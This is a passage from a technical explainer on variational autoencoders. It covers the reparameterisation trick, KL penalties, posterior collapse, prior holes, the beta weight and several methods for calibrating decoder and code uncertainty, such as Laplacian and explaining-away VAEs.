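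### Drawing a random code without losing the gradient

Training adjusts the encoder's weights by gradients, but a random draw has no derivative with respect to the distribution it came from. Both groups solved this by moving the randomness outside the network. The program draws $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and computes

$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

The code has the right distribution, and once $\varepsilon$ is fixed it changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

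Suppose the loss is $z^2$, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. A draw of $\varepsilon = 0.4$ gives $z = 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$. The slope of the loss is $2z = 2.4$ with respect to $\mu$ and $2z\varepsilon = 0.96$ with respect to $\sigma$. Over many draws, these slopes average 2 and 1, which are the exact slopes of the average loss, $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Kingma and Welling rejected the usual estimator, which does not use this trick, because its results varied too much from draw to draw. With the trick, one draw per image was enough when they processed images in batches of 100.

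### What a precise code costs

When the prior is standard normal and the encoder outputs bell curves, the KL term has an exact formula, so it needs no sampling:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A code number with mean 0 and spread 1 costs nothing because it matches the prior. One with mean 1 and spread 0.5 costs

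$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.39) \approx 0.82 \text{ nats},$$

and one with mean 5 and spread 0.01 costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(25 + 0.0001 - 1 + 9.21) \approx 16.6 \text{ nats}.$$

The isolated, precise code would have to make the input about seven million times as probable to offset its extra 15.8 nats of penalty. Of its total penalty of 16.6 nats, 12.5 come from its distance from the centre and 4.1 from its precision. Making the code ten times more precise would add only 2.3 nats, but a code with no spread, like those of a plain autoencoder, would have an infinite penalty.

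The formula also fixes the scale of the codes, which is arbitrary in a plain autoencoder. Shrinking the means without shrinking the spreads makes the differences between the means small relative to the noise, while shrinking both increases the penalty for small spreads. Enlarging the codes increases the $\mu^2$ term.

### How noise in the code smooths the decoder

During training, the decoder receives not the centre $\mu$ but a random code near it, so it has to reconstruct the input from a whole neighbourhood of codes. The Taylor argument that linked denoising to contraction also applies here. For narrow spreads, ignoring curvature,

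$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - g(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\rVert^2 \approx \lVert x - g(\mu)\rVert^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right\rVert^2.$$

The extra sum penalises the decoder's Jacobian, giving the most weight to the code numbers with the widest spread. The contractive autoencoder penalised the encoder's Jacobian instead.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, worked out what happens when the encoder can choose its spreads. Let $\tau^2$ be the decoder's fixed variance per pixel, and let $J_j$ be the length of the $j$-th column of its Jacobian. The parts of the loss that depend on $\sigma_j$ are then $\sigma_j^2 J_j^2/2\tau^2$ from the reconstruction and $(\sigma_j^2 - \ln \sigma_j^2)/2$ from the KL term. Their sum is smallest at

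$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{1 + J_j^2/\tau^2}.$$

The encoder therefore uses narrow spreads where the decoder is steep and wide ones where it is flat. Substituting this spread into the loss leaves a penalty of $\tfrac12 \ln(1 + J_j^2/\tau^2)$. With $\tau = 1$, a sensitivity of 3 gives a spread of 0.32 and a penalty of 1.15 nats, while a sensitivity of 30 gives a spread of 0.03 and a penalty of 3.40 nats. With the spread fixed at 0.32, making the decoder ten times as steep would make the noise penalty a hundred times as large, so a VAE penalizes a steep decoder much less than a model with fixed noise would.

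Kumar and Poole checked the approximation on MNIST with a code of 12 numbers. It stayed close to the real objective over a wide range of settings and was closest when the codes were precise. They also trained a network on photographs of faces, using a version of the derived penalty and no random codes. Its generated images were about as good as the VAE's, which supports their explanation of what the noise does.

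The penalty acts only near the training codes. Suppose again that the data take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and that the encoder gives them codes centred on −0.98 and 0.98, each with a spread of 0.2. The best decoder returns the average of the inputs that could have led to each code, which in this case is

$$g(z) = \tanh(24.5z).$$

The noise has filled the region within two spreads of 0.98 with codes that decode to almost exactly 1. But moving the code from −0.05 to 0.05 changes the output from −0.84 to 0.84. The best denoiser had the same kind of abrupt change in input space. Only about one or two training codes in a million fall within 0.05 of zero, so a real decoder might behave quite differently there.

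The encoder is even less constrained, since noise in the code does not penalise its Jacobian. In the same example, it could send every negative input to −0.98 and every positive input to 0.98 without any loss. A tiny change in input across zero would then flip the output from −1 to 1. The ELBO does not rule this out, and researchers later looked for such jumps in the output of real VAEs by deliberately altering images.

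Random codes can also make the layout of the latent space less arbitrary. Rotating all the codes around the origin preserves the normal prior, as in Hauberg's argument, but tilts the posteriors. An encoder with independent components cannot represent a tilted bell curve unless the spreads are equal. The ELBO therefore falls, even though the decoder can undo the rotation and keep $p(x)$ the same. Kumar and Poole trained small VAEs repeatedly on 4,000 points made from known codes, and the runs with the highest ELBO reached the same orientation. They add that larger networks still give different results from different starting weights, possibly because training does not reach the best solution.

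### The first experiments

Both groups compared their method with wake-sleep, an older algorithm that also trains an encoder and a decoder but alternates between two objectives. Kingma and Welling ran the comparison on MNIST and a small set of photographs of one man's face. Their method converged faster and reached a better bound for every code length they tried. Codes longer than necessary did not cause overfitting, and they attributed this to the KL term.

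Rezende and colleagues reported the average of $-\ln p(x)$ on MNIST test digits with every pixel turned black or white. Lower is better.

| Model | Nats per test digit |
|---|---|
| Factor analysis, a linear latent variable model | 106.00 |
| Wake-sleep | 91.3 |
| VAE, independent spreads | 87.30 |
| VAE, spreads with one shared direction | 86.60 |
| Best rival model, a deep belief network | 84.55 |

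The better VAE scored 4.7 nats higher than wake-sleep, which means it typically assigned a test digit about 110 times as much probability as wake-sleep did. Its result was competitive but not the best of the time.

Testing on new digits was essential because the KL term penalises memorisation but does not prevent it. A decoder powerful enough to store all 60,000 training digits could give each one its own small region of codes. The loss would then be about $\ln 60{,}000 \approx 11$ nats per training digit, far below 87, but the model would be useless on new digits. The VAE's objective also did not remove the need for denoising. Rezende and colleagues found that the encoder could not give accurate inferences for unseen data without measures such as adding noise to its inputs and to the sampled codes.

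The missing-pixel experiment by Rezende and colleagues comes closest to a test of uncertainty. They hid a square region of an image, or 60 or 80 per cent of the pixels at random, and had the model fill the gaps repeatedly. In some cases the completion changed from a 9 to a 7, or from an 8 to a 6. A denoising autoencoder would have returned one image, perhaps an average of the two digits. Rezende and colleagues took the changes as a sign that the model reflected real ambiguity. They did not check calibration, that is, whether digits completed as a 9 in 70 per cent of runs were really 9s 70 per cent of the time.

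### Three kinds of uncertainty

A VAE represents uncertainty about the code with $q(z \mid x)$ and uncertainty about the output, given the code, with $p(x \mid z)$. It does not represent uncertainty about the network's weights.

Uncertainty about the code does not measure how familiar an input is. In the linear example, the posterior's variance is 0.09 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 100$. The variance calculated from a denoiser has the same limitation. The estimate of $\ln p(x)$ is a better candidate for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since it falls from −1.4 at $x = 1$ to about −4,546 at $x = 100$, although tests on photographs later revealed problems with it.

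Random codes also add little to the uncertainty about the output. With the best spreads from the formula above, each number in the code adds $\sigma_j^2 J_j^2$ to the total variance over all the pixels, which is always less than $\tau^2$. A code of 20 numbers therefore adds less than $20\tau^2$, while the decoder's own variance over 784 pixels is $784\tau^2$. Under this approximation, the codes contribute less than 3 per cent of the total. If $\tau$ is the same for every image, the stated uncertainty is nearly the same too, as it was for the plain autoencoder. The decoder can instead output a spread for each pixel, as it did in Kingma and Welling's experiments on faces, but training fits that spread only where there are data.

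Ignoring uncertainty about the weights matters most far from the training data. Suppose two decoders agree near every training code, but for a code of 4, far from those codes, one outputs 1 and the other outputs 5. The training data give no reason to prefer either. A standard VAE keeps only one set of weights, so its output and the spread around it come from a single decoder. A model that kept both could use the difference of 4 between their outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

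Kingma and Welling knew about this omission. An appendix to their paper derives a version with a probability distribution over the weights, but they left experiments with it to future work. In the experiments they ran, they used a prior on the weights only to find a single best set. The exact posterior over the weights is as hard to compute as the posterior over the codes, so it needs its own approximation. Miani and colleagues tried a standard way of learning a Gaussian distribution over an autoencoder's weights, found it too brittle for practical use, and developed a different method.

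### Empty regions under the prior

The KL term compares each input's codes with the prior separately. It does not require the codes of all the inputs, taken together, to fill the prior evenly. The combined distribution, called the aggregate posterior $q(z)$, is the average of $q(z \mid x)$ over the training data. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) uses a known identity to separate what the average KL term pays for:

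$$\text{average KL} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + I(x;z).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much information the code carries about which input produced it. In the example with codes at −0.98 and 0.98, the penalty is 1.61 nats per input. Of this, 0.69 nats, or $\ln 2$, comes from telling the two inputs apart, and the other 0.92 comes from the mismatch with the prior.

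The prior in that example puts 38 per cent of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, but less than 1 per cent of the training codes fall there. Researchers call such a region a prior hole. *D2C* (2021) defines it as a region with a large share of the prior and a very small share of the aggregate posterior, so the decoder has had almost no training on codes that a user will often draw. More training would not close the hole completely, because two bell curves can add up to a standard normal only if each is already a standard normal, and then the code would contain no information about the input. With thousands of inputs, the aggregate posterior can match the prior much more closely, but in practice holes remain.

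Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*, measured how much the holes harm generated images. They trained an ordinary VAE, then fitted a new prior that draws codes from places where the real codes lie. They scored the images by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The new prior reduced it from 19.34 to 8.10 on MNIST, from 48.73 to 35.90 on faces and from 108.6 to 76.43 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Because the prior was fitted after the VAE, the improvement came from better codes rather than a better decoder. On CIFAR-10, an autoencoder without random codes did slightly better, with an FID of 74.16.

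Someone who only reconstructs familiar images may never encounter a hole. But the encoder can map an unfamiliar or altered input to a code inside one, where the output depends on how the network happens to interpolate. Holes also make it unreliable to judge an input by how probable its code is under the prior. In the example, 0 is the most probable code, yet almost no training input is encoded there.

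Diffusion models avoid the mismatch because their fixed process of adding noise turns any data into the same normal distribution, as *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. For VAEs, the usual remedy is a more flexible prior. But *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that ordinary VAEs trained on text had no holes until researchers tried to fix a different failure, in which the codes match the prior because they carry no information.

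### When the decoder ignores the code

That failure is called posterior collapse. The encoder returns roughly the prior for every input, the KL term drops to zero, and the decoder produces its output without using the code. Collapse can also affect only some of the numbers in the code, and *λ-VAE* (2026) still treats it as an open problem. A collapsed code is perfectly stable because it does not respond to the input. The uncertainty it encodes is also correct, since the code contains no information about the input.

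One explanation is that the decoder is still poor early in training, so informative codes bring little benefit but incur the full KL penalty. In their 2019 introduction, Kingma and Welling describe how training can settle into a state with uninformative codes and have trouble leaving it. One remedy raises the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1 over many epochs. Another, called free bits, removes the benefit of reducing the information in a group of code numbers below a set minimum. Kingma and Welling report that minimums from 0.125 to 2 nats worked well.

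These remedies help only if the best solution uses the code. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that collapse can instead follow from the data and the settings. By their criterion, collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction.

A linear decoder shows why this happens. Suppose the data vary in two independent directions, with variances of 1 and 0.05, and the decoder's variance $\tau^2$ is fixed at 0.2. In each direction, the decoder multiplies a standard normal code by $w$ and adds noise, so its outputs have variance $w^2 + 0.2$. This matches the first direction if $w^2 = 0.8$. In the second direction, the noise alone exceeds the variance of the data, so the best choice is $w = 0$ and that part of the code collapses. If $\tau^2$ were above 1, the whole code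 would collapse. Raising the KL weight slowly would not help, because the optimum of the final objective would still be an empty code. The common convention of setting $\tau$ to 1 for pixels that run from 0 to 1 therefore risks collapse as well as being badly calibrated.

A very powerful decoder can also cause collapse. If it can predict each pixel from the ones before it, it may model the data well without any code. Using a code would then add to the KL penalty and improve the fit only a little.

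### Why the outputs blur

VAEs have a reputation for blurry images. One cause is that the decoder averages inputs whose codes overlap, much as denoisers average the inputs they can't tell apart. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* derives the general result for a Gaussian decoder, and *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, gives the same explanation.

In 2019 Kingma and Welling gave another cause, the direction of the KL divergence between the data and the model. This divergence rises sharply when the model gives a real input almost no probability, but only slightly when it gives probability to inputs that never occur. A model that can't fit the data exactly therefore spreads its probability too widely. For example, the bell curve that best fits the values −1 and 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is 0.40 at 0, where there are no data, but only 0.24 at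 −1 and 1.

Blur partly reflects uncertainty, since an average is a reasonable output when several inputs could have produced the same code. But a blurred output does not show whether the uncertainty is about the edge of a stroke or the identity of the digit.

A stronger decoder gives sharper images. PixelVAE's decoder, for example, predicts each pixel from those already generated. But *Likelihood-Free Variational Autoencoders* (2025) notes that such decoders often lead to posterior collapse, in which the code carries little information about the input. Designers therefore have to balance sharp images against informative codes.

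### The beta weight

The usual control for this balance is a weight $\beta$ on the KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x \mid z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

A model trained this way is a β-VAE, which Kumar and Poole credit to Higgins and colleagues (2017). With $\beta = 1$ it is an ordinary VAE. The larger $\beta$ is, the more heavily the objective penalizes informative codes. When $\beta$ is not 1, the objective is no longer exactly the ELBO of the stated model.

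For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance $\tau^2$, changing $\beta$ is the same as changing the variance. The reconstruction term is the squared error divided by $2\tau^2$, so dividing the whole objective by $\beta$ gives an ordinary VAE with decoder variance $\beta\tau^2$. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) finds the same equivalence in the decoder's Jacobian. Kingma and Welling had counted the lack of an extra regularisation constant to tune as an advantage of the VAE, but a fixed decoder variance acts as such a constant.

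In the linear example with $\tau^2 = 0.2$, the reconstruction keeps 80 per cent of the first coordinate when $\beta$ is 1. When $\beta$ is 4, the effective variance is 0.8 and the reconstruction keeps only 20 per cent. A small change in the input then moves the output a quarter as far, but only because the output contains less of the input. When $\beta$ reaches 5, the code collapses completely. Real image models show a similar trade-off. Kumar and Poole's generated faces became blurrier at large values of $\beta$, and *VIVAT* (2025) describes how a heavier KL term makes the latent space smoother but loses fine detail. Researchers have separately tested whether a larger $\beta$ also protects a VAE against deliberately altered images.

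The choice of $\beta$ also changes the uncertainty in the encoder's output. In the linear example, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 raises the variance of the first code number from 0.2 to 0.8. The data and the decoder's variance are unchanged, so the code looks four times as uncertain only because the engineer chose a different $\beta$.

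## Decoder uncertainty on handwritten digits is smallest far from the data

A VAE's decoder can output a variance for every pixel as well as a mean, so its uncertainty estimate need not depend on a constant that an engineer chose. To see what such a decoder learns, Miani and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST. Its code had only two numbers, so they could map the latent space and colour each point by the variance of the image decoded there.

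Within a decoded digit, the variances were highest at the edges of strokes, which makes sense because slightly different handwriting can turn a black pixel white there. But across the map, the variances were smallest far from the codes of the training digits, where the decoder had no data and should have been uncertain.

The map comes from a single network, and the low variances might appear elsewhere after another training run. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) had included a similar map for simpler data, in which the variance away from the data was sometimes high and sometimes low. In general, the variance in empty regions is arbitrary, and the MNIST map is a bad case of this problem.

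### The price of misplaced certainty

For one pixel with the true value $x$, a decoder that outputs the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ pays a penalty of

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma,$$

plus a constant. Suppose the mean is wrong by 0.5. With a spread of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. With a spread of 0.05, it is 50 − 3.00 = 47.00. The false certainty costs about 47 nats, which means that the decoder gave the true value about $3 \times 10^{20}$ times less density than it could have.

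As with the KL divergence, overestimating the spread adds far less to the loss than underestimating it. If the mean is wrong by only 0.05, a spread of 0.5 gives a loss about 1.8 nats higher than a spread of 0.05. A decoder with no information about a region would therefore do best to output a large variance there.

Another reason the likelihood favours large variances in empty regions is that the density $p(x)$ averages the decoder's bell curves over all codes under the prior, including codes that no training image uses. A narrow bell curve at such a code puts its share of the probability on images that never occur, while a wide one puts a little of it on real images. Miani and colleagues illustrate this with a small mixture of bell curves whose centres and weights they held fixed. As they raised the likelihood, the curves far from the data widened and the curve near the data narrowed.

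But this incentive is very weak. Suppose the only data value is 0, and half of the prior's probability is on codes that decode to 0 with a spread of 0.1, while the other half is on codes that decode to 3. The best spread for the second half is 3, which raises the density at 0 by about 2 per cent, or the log density by 0.02 nats. With 784 pixels instead of one, the gain is almost zero.

VAE training misses even this small gain. To estimate the ELBO, training samples codes from $q(z \mid x)$, so nearly all of them fall close to the codes of training images. The variance network almost never receives a code from an empty region, and its output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate. Miani and colleagues argue that the same is true of other kinds of decoder distribution and of the spread that the encoder outputs.

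### Learned variances can be too small near the data as well

Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, studied the problem in ordinary curve fitting. They took noisy points from a wavy curve, with inputs between 0 and 10 and noise that grew with the input. One network learned the mean and another the variance. Within the range of the data, the predicted mean was almost perfect, but the predicted variance was much too small. The predicted variance also did not grow outside that range, where the predicted mean was wrong.

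Fitting a mean and variance to a single observation shows why learned variances come out too small. The mean moves to the observation, the error drops to zero, and the density keeps rising as the variance shrinks. With two observations, 1 and 3, the best mean is 2 and the average squared error is 1, but the usual unbiased estimate of the variance is 2. Networks train on small random batches, so a point often has no near neighbours in its batch. Like the single observation, it then provides information about the mean but not the variance. The gradients are also divided by the variance, so the points with the smallest predicted variances have the most influence on training.

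Detlefsen and colleagues filled each batch with neighbouring points, never updated the mean and the variance in the same step, replaced the single variance with a distribution over variances, and, far from the data, pulled the variance towards a preset value. Combining these four changes gave the best likelihood on 10 of 13 standard regression datasets, and the ordinary pair of networks came last on all 13. The neighbouring batches and the distribution over variances helped most, which is unsurprising because a test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains few points far from that data.

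The same caution applies to VAEs. In *Improving Representation Learning through Variational Autoencoding*, Lin (2022) optimised the decoder's variance to balance the two terms of the ELBO, which improved the likelihood. A better likelihood on familiar images is useful, but it isn't evidence about the variance far from them.

### Building in growth away from the codes

Arvanitidis and colleagues had proposed a remedy for VAEs in 2017. Their network outputs the precision, which is one divided by the variance, and they built it so that the precision must fall towards zero far from the training codes. For each pixel, the precision at a code $z$ is

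$$\beta(z) = \sum_k w_k\, e^{-\lambda_k \lVert z - c_k\rVert^2} + \zeta.$$

The points $c_k$ are centres placed among the training codes, the weights $w_k$ are positive, $\lambda_k$ sets how fast a centre's influence fades, and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

With one centre at 0, $w = 100$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, the precision at the centre is about 100 and the spread is 0.1. The spread rises to 0.27 at a code of 2 and to 4.8 at a code of 4. It can never exceed 10, the value $\zeta$ alone would give.

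To fit the network, Arvanitidis and colleagues first train the VAE with a constant variance. They then encode the training data, cluster the codes, put a centre in each cluster and fit the weights. In their two-dimensional example, the variance rose outside the data and between two clusters, where a plain autoencoder can place a false digit. The new variances also improved the likelihood of held-out data.

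The improved variances also gave better distances between codes. Arvanitidis and colleagues measured the length of a path through the latent space by how much the decoder's mean and spread change along it. Paths through uncertain regions become long, so the shortest path between two codes tends to stay near the data. They used these distances to group MNIST digits without labels. The F-measure, which scores agreement with the true labels, rose from 78 to 94 per cent for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65 to 81 per cent for 5, 6 and 9.

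This design corrects the variance map directly, but only because an engineer decided that distance from the codes should count as uncertainty. How fast the variance grows depends on a constant that the user sets. The variance also depends only on the code, so it stays small for an unfamiliar input that the encoder maps to a familiar code. In the earlier diagonal example, the point (1, 0) would get a small variance because its code, 0.5, is in the middle of the normal codes.

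### Uncertainty from disagreement between networks

A standard VAE uses a network to predict uncertainty. Miani and colleagues conclude from their map that this prediction is no more reliable than any other network output in a region without data. They suggest deducing uncertainty instead, by finding many sets of weights that fit the data and measuring how much their outputs differ. This way, no network has to learn to predict uncertainty where it has no training data.

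The simplest way to estimate decoder uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several autoencoders from different random starting weights. A second method, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random selection of units each time the network runs. Miani and colleagues developed a third, the Laplacian autoencoder, which puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights of both the encoder and the decoder.

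The Gaussian comes from the shape of the loss. If $L(\theta)$ is the loss for the weights $\theta$, Bayesian methods take the probability of those weights to be proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$. At the best weights $\theta^*$ the slope is zero, so nearby

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. This is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian with centre $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, apart from a constant. Weights that the data pin down have high curvature and a narrow spread, and weights that hardly affect the loss have a wide one. The method is called the Laplace approximation.

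Suppose a decoder with one weight, $g(z) = wz$, is trained on 100 examples whose squared codes average 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature is the sum of the squared codes, 100, and the standard deviation of $w$ is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. If we sample several values of $w$, the decoders' outputs differ by about 0.1 at a code of 1 and by about 1 at a code of 10. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data even though no part of the model outputs a variance.

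That growth depends on the type of network. The saturated unit $s(20x-10)$ returns 1 at $x = 100$, and still does if its weight changes slightly. Sampled networks built from such units could therefore give similar outputs far from the data and all be wrong.

### Fitting the spread after training or during it

The version of the method that takes less compute trains an ordinary autoencoder and computes the Hessian once, after training. On MNIST, the uncertainty in the resulting variance map grew away from the digits, as hoped. But the variances within each image had little to do with strokes or edges.

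The version that Miani and colleagues prefer fits the Gaussian throughout training. Each step samples one set of weights, reconstructs a batch of images with it, and moves the centre of the Gaussian to reduce the error. The step then updates the curvature by

$$H_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)H + J^\top J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights and $\alpha$ is a small constant. Because training passes over the same images many times, the curvature would grow without limit if old contributions did not fade, and the spread of the weights would shrink to nothing.

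Miani and colleagues compared the two versions using two-number codes. When they averaged the outputs of the sampled networks, the squared errors were similar, at 27.1 for the version fitted after training and 25.7 for the one fitted during training. But the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was 283.3 for the first and 25.8 for the second. Averaging had hidden how badly the individual networks sampled after training reconstructed the data. The curvature at one point describes the loss only close to that point, and the Gaussian had spread into weights that did not fit the data. Sampling during training avoids this because it moves the Gaussian's centre to a place where the neighbouring weights work too.

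### Memory limits

The Hessian of a small network with 100,000 weights has $10^{10}$ entries, which fill 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. The Laplacian autoencoder therefore keeps only the diagonal, one number for each weight. Computing even the exact diagonal took too much memory for large images. With a five-layer convolutional network, it exhausted an 11-gigabyte graphics card on colour images of about 36 by 36 pixels. Miani and colleagues derived an approximation that needs less memory, in proportion to the number of pixels, and used it on photographs of faces at 64 by 64.

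Keeping only the diagonal of the table can hide uncertainty. Suppose the loss is $50(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, so the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference. The diagonal gives each weight an independent spread of 0.1, which implies that the difference is known to within about 0.14, when it could be anything. An output that depends on the difference would look far too certain. But keeping more of the table is not always better in practice. A common approximation that keeps some of the links between weights had a negative log-likelihood of 9,684 when Miani and colleagues fitted it after training.

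### Calibration on half-hidden digits

To test calibration, Miani and colleagues hid the upper half of MNIST digits and had each model fill it in several times. The lower half of a 5 could also belong to a 3, and the lower half of a 7 could belong to a 9. The Laplacian autoencoder produced different digits from the same half, whereas the VAE in this test produced only one. The researchers then used a classifier to label the completed images and averaged its probabilities over the completions.

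To measure calibration, they grouped the classifications by stated confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share of classifications in that group that were correct. The table gives the average and largest gaps between the two, and smaller gaps mean better calibration.

| Method | Squared error | Accuracy (%) | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | – | 53 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
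| VAE | 104.7 | 22 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Dropout autoencoder | 106.1 | 45 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble of five autoencoders | 96.2 | 53 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Laplacian, fitted afterwards | 101.6 | 51 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Laplacian, fitted during training | 99.6 | 53 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Fitting the Gaussian during training cut the average gap from 0.16 to 0.12, while fitting it afterwards gave no improvement over the classifier alone. The ensemble matched the better Laplacian version on the average gap and had a lower squared error, but it requires training and storing five networks. Estimating uncertainty did not help by itself, since the dropout autoencoder had the worst calibration.

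The test is indirect because it measures the calibration of a classifier that received the completed images. A direct test would check whether 68 per cent of pixels fall within one stated spread of their reconstructed values. The VAE scored slightly better than the Laplacian autoencoder on the likelihood of the reconstructions (−104.8 against −106.3), and the ensemble scored best at −100.9.

Miani and colleagues also trained the models on Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested whether their uncertainty rose for handwritten digits. The Laplacian autoencoder fitted during training separated the two sets better than the other models did, using the variance of either the codes or the outputs. The dropout autoencoder also separated them well, but its variance was higher for the clothing it had trained on than for the digits. A user who took low variance as a sign of reliability,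 and had no unfamiliar images to check against, would have trusted its outputs for the digits more than those for the clothing.

The advantage of the Laplacian design was larger in networks with many more weights than they needed. In a separate test, Miani and colleagues used ten labelled examples to predict 40 attributes of faces from codes. The Laplacian design was 74 per cent accurate, against 73 for a plain autoencoder and 72 for a VAE, but they do not regard the difference as significant.

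### Code uncertainty that ignores blur and low contrast

The spread that a VAE's encoder gives to each code can misrepresent uncertainty even on ordinary images. An image with no contrast contains no information about its content, so the encoder should return the prior. As contrast rises, the spread should narrow. In *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) trained a VAE on small patches of natural photographs and found that the spread did not narrow as contrast rose, nor did it return to the width of the prior as contrast approached zero.

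Catoni and colleagues trained a VAE on chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, then gradually degraded the test images with blur and noise. The spread of the codes stayed low and almost constant, even after the original X-ray had become unrecognisable. A VAE trained on MNIST reconstructed X-rays and images with shuffled pixels as digit-like shapes, with no increase in code uncertainty.

Better inference would not necessarily solve this. In the linear example from the previous section, where $x$ is $z$ plus noise with a variance of 0.1, the exact posterior has a variance of 0.09 for every input. In such a model, an encoder that assigns the same uncertainty to a faint image and a sharp one is correct, and the fault lies in the model, which does not account for contrast.

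Catoni and colleagues therefore changed the decoder. Their explaining-away VAE adds one positive number $s$ to the code and multiplies the decoder's output by it, so the reconstruction is $s\,g(z)$. In the linear example, $x$ becomes $sz$ plus noise, and for a given $s$ the posterior variance of $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+s^2/0.1}.$$

This variance is 0.09 when $s$ is 1, 0.91 when $s$ is 0.1, and 1 when $s$ is 0, which is the variance of the prior. The encoder can now treat a faint image as mostly noise by assigning it a small $s$, which widens the distribution of the other code numbers.

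With the change, uncertainty behaved as expected in all these tests, falling with contrast in the photographs, rising with blur and noise in the X-rays, and being higher for unfamiliar images. Catoni and colleagues also blended MNIST digits, making one blend for each of the 45 possible pairs. Uncertainty should peak somewhere in the middle of a blend, and it did for 44 pairs with the new model but only 14 with the standard VAE. Training on the photographs took 67 hours instead of 62.

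They also tried dropout and a training method that draws several codes for each image instead of one, but neither corrected the standard VAE. That fits the linear example, where the model's assumptions determine the width of the code. Sampling different weights would not add a contrast variable to a model that lacks one.

For a linear decoder, Catoni and colleagues show that $s$ increases with the contrast of the input and with the cosine of the angle between the input and its reconstruction. An unfamiliar image usually lies at a wide angle to its reconstruction, which lowers $s$ and raises the uncertainty. But higher contrast can cancel this out, and doubling it makes up for a cosine of 0.5. The point (100, 100) in the diagonal example, which the network reconstructs perfectly, has a cosine of 1 and a very high contrast, so the model would assign it extremely low uncertainty.

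The tests show that the stated uncertainty changes in the right direction, which is a weaker property than calibration. Catoni and colleagues found that this carries over to classifiers, which were less certain about blended digits and X-rays when trained on codes from the new model than when trained on codes from a standard VAE. Lin had earlier reported better-calibrated predictions from a classifier that included a standard VAE, so that model's code uncertainty also has some use for this purpose.

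### Evidential VAEs

A recent alternative adds another layer of uncertainty to the code. Evidential learning trains a network to output a distribution over the parameters of a distribution. Wang (2026), in *ELVAE*, applied this to the VAE's encoder. Wang's encoder treats the centre and spread of each code number as uncertain and outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe how they could vary. The uncertainty about the centre and the expected variance around it are

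$$u_{\text{centre}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}, \qquad u_{\text{around}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}.$$

The decoder cannot distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. With $\alpha = 3$, $\nu = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, both are 0.5. Changing $\nu$ to 3 and $\beta$ to 1.5 makes them 0.25 and 0.75. If $\gamma$ is the same, both settings give the same distribution of codes, and therefore the same reconstructions. Wang shows that the KL term uses the prior to divide the uncertainty between the two kinds, so the data do not measure them separately.

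Wang tested whether the uncertainty about the centre identifies fragile codes by adding noise to the codes of 10,000 test images, decoding them, and counting how often a separate classifier changed its label. Over three training runs, the label changed 1.98 times as often for the most uncertain fifth of images as for the least uncertain fifth on MNIST, and 1.66 times as often on Fashion-MNIST. Much of this difference came from the test's design, because codes with higher uncertainty received more noise. When Wang used the same noise scale for all images of a class, the ratios fell to 1.33 and 1.16.

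The ratio of the two uncertainties, $1/\nu$, was a better predictor of fragility. In one MNIST network, with equal noise for every image and every code number, the fifth of images with the highest $1/\nu$ changed label 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for the fifth with the lowest.

The evidential score hardly worked as a warning of bad output. Wang decoded the centre of each code without noise and tested whether the uncertainty about that centre predicted a wrong label. The AUC was 0.535 on MNIST and 0.468 on Fashion-MNIST, where more uncertain images were slightly less likely to be wrong. A standard VAE's code variance did a little better, at 0.563 and 0.525, and the evidential model's own reconstruction error did better still, at 0.630 and 0.618. Wang therefore recommends the evidential score for exploring how sensitive a code is, not for judging image quality. The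 evidential model's four numbers also come straight from the encoder, so they depend on extrapolation far from the training data, as the variance on the MNIST map did.

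## Models trained on photographs give house numbers higher likelihood

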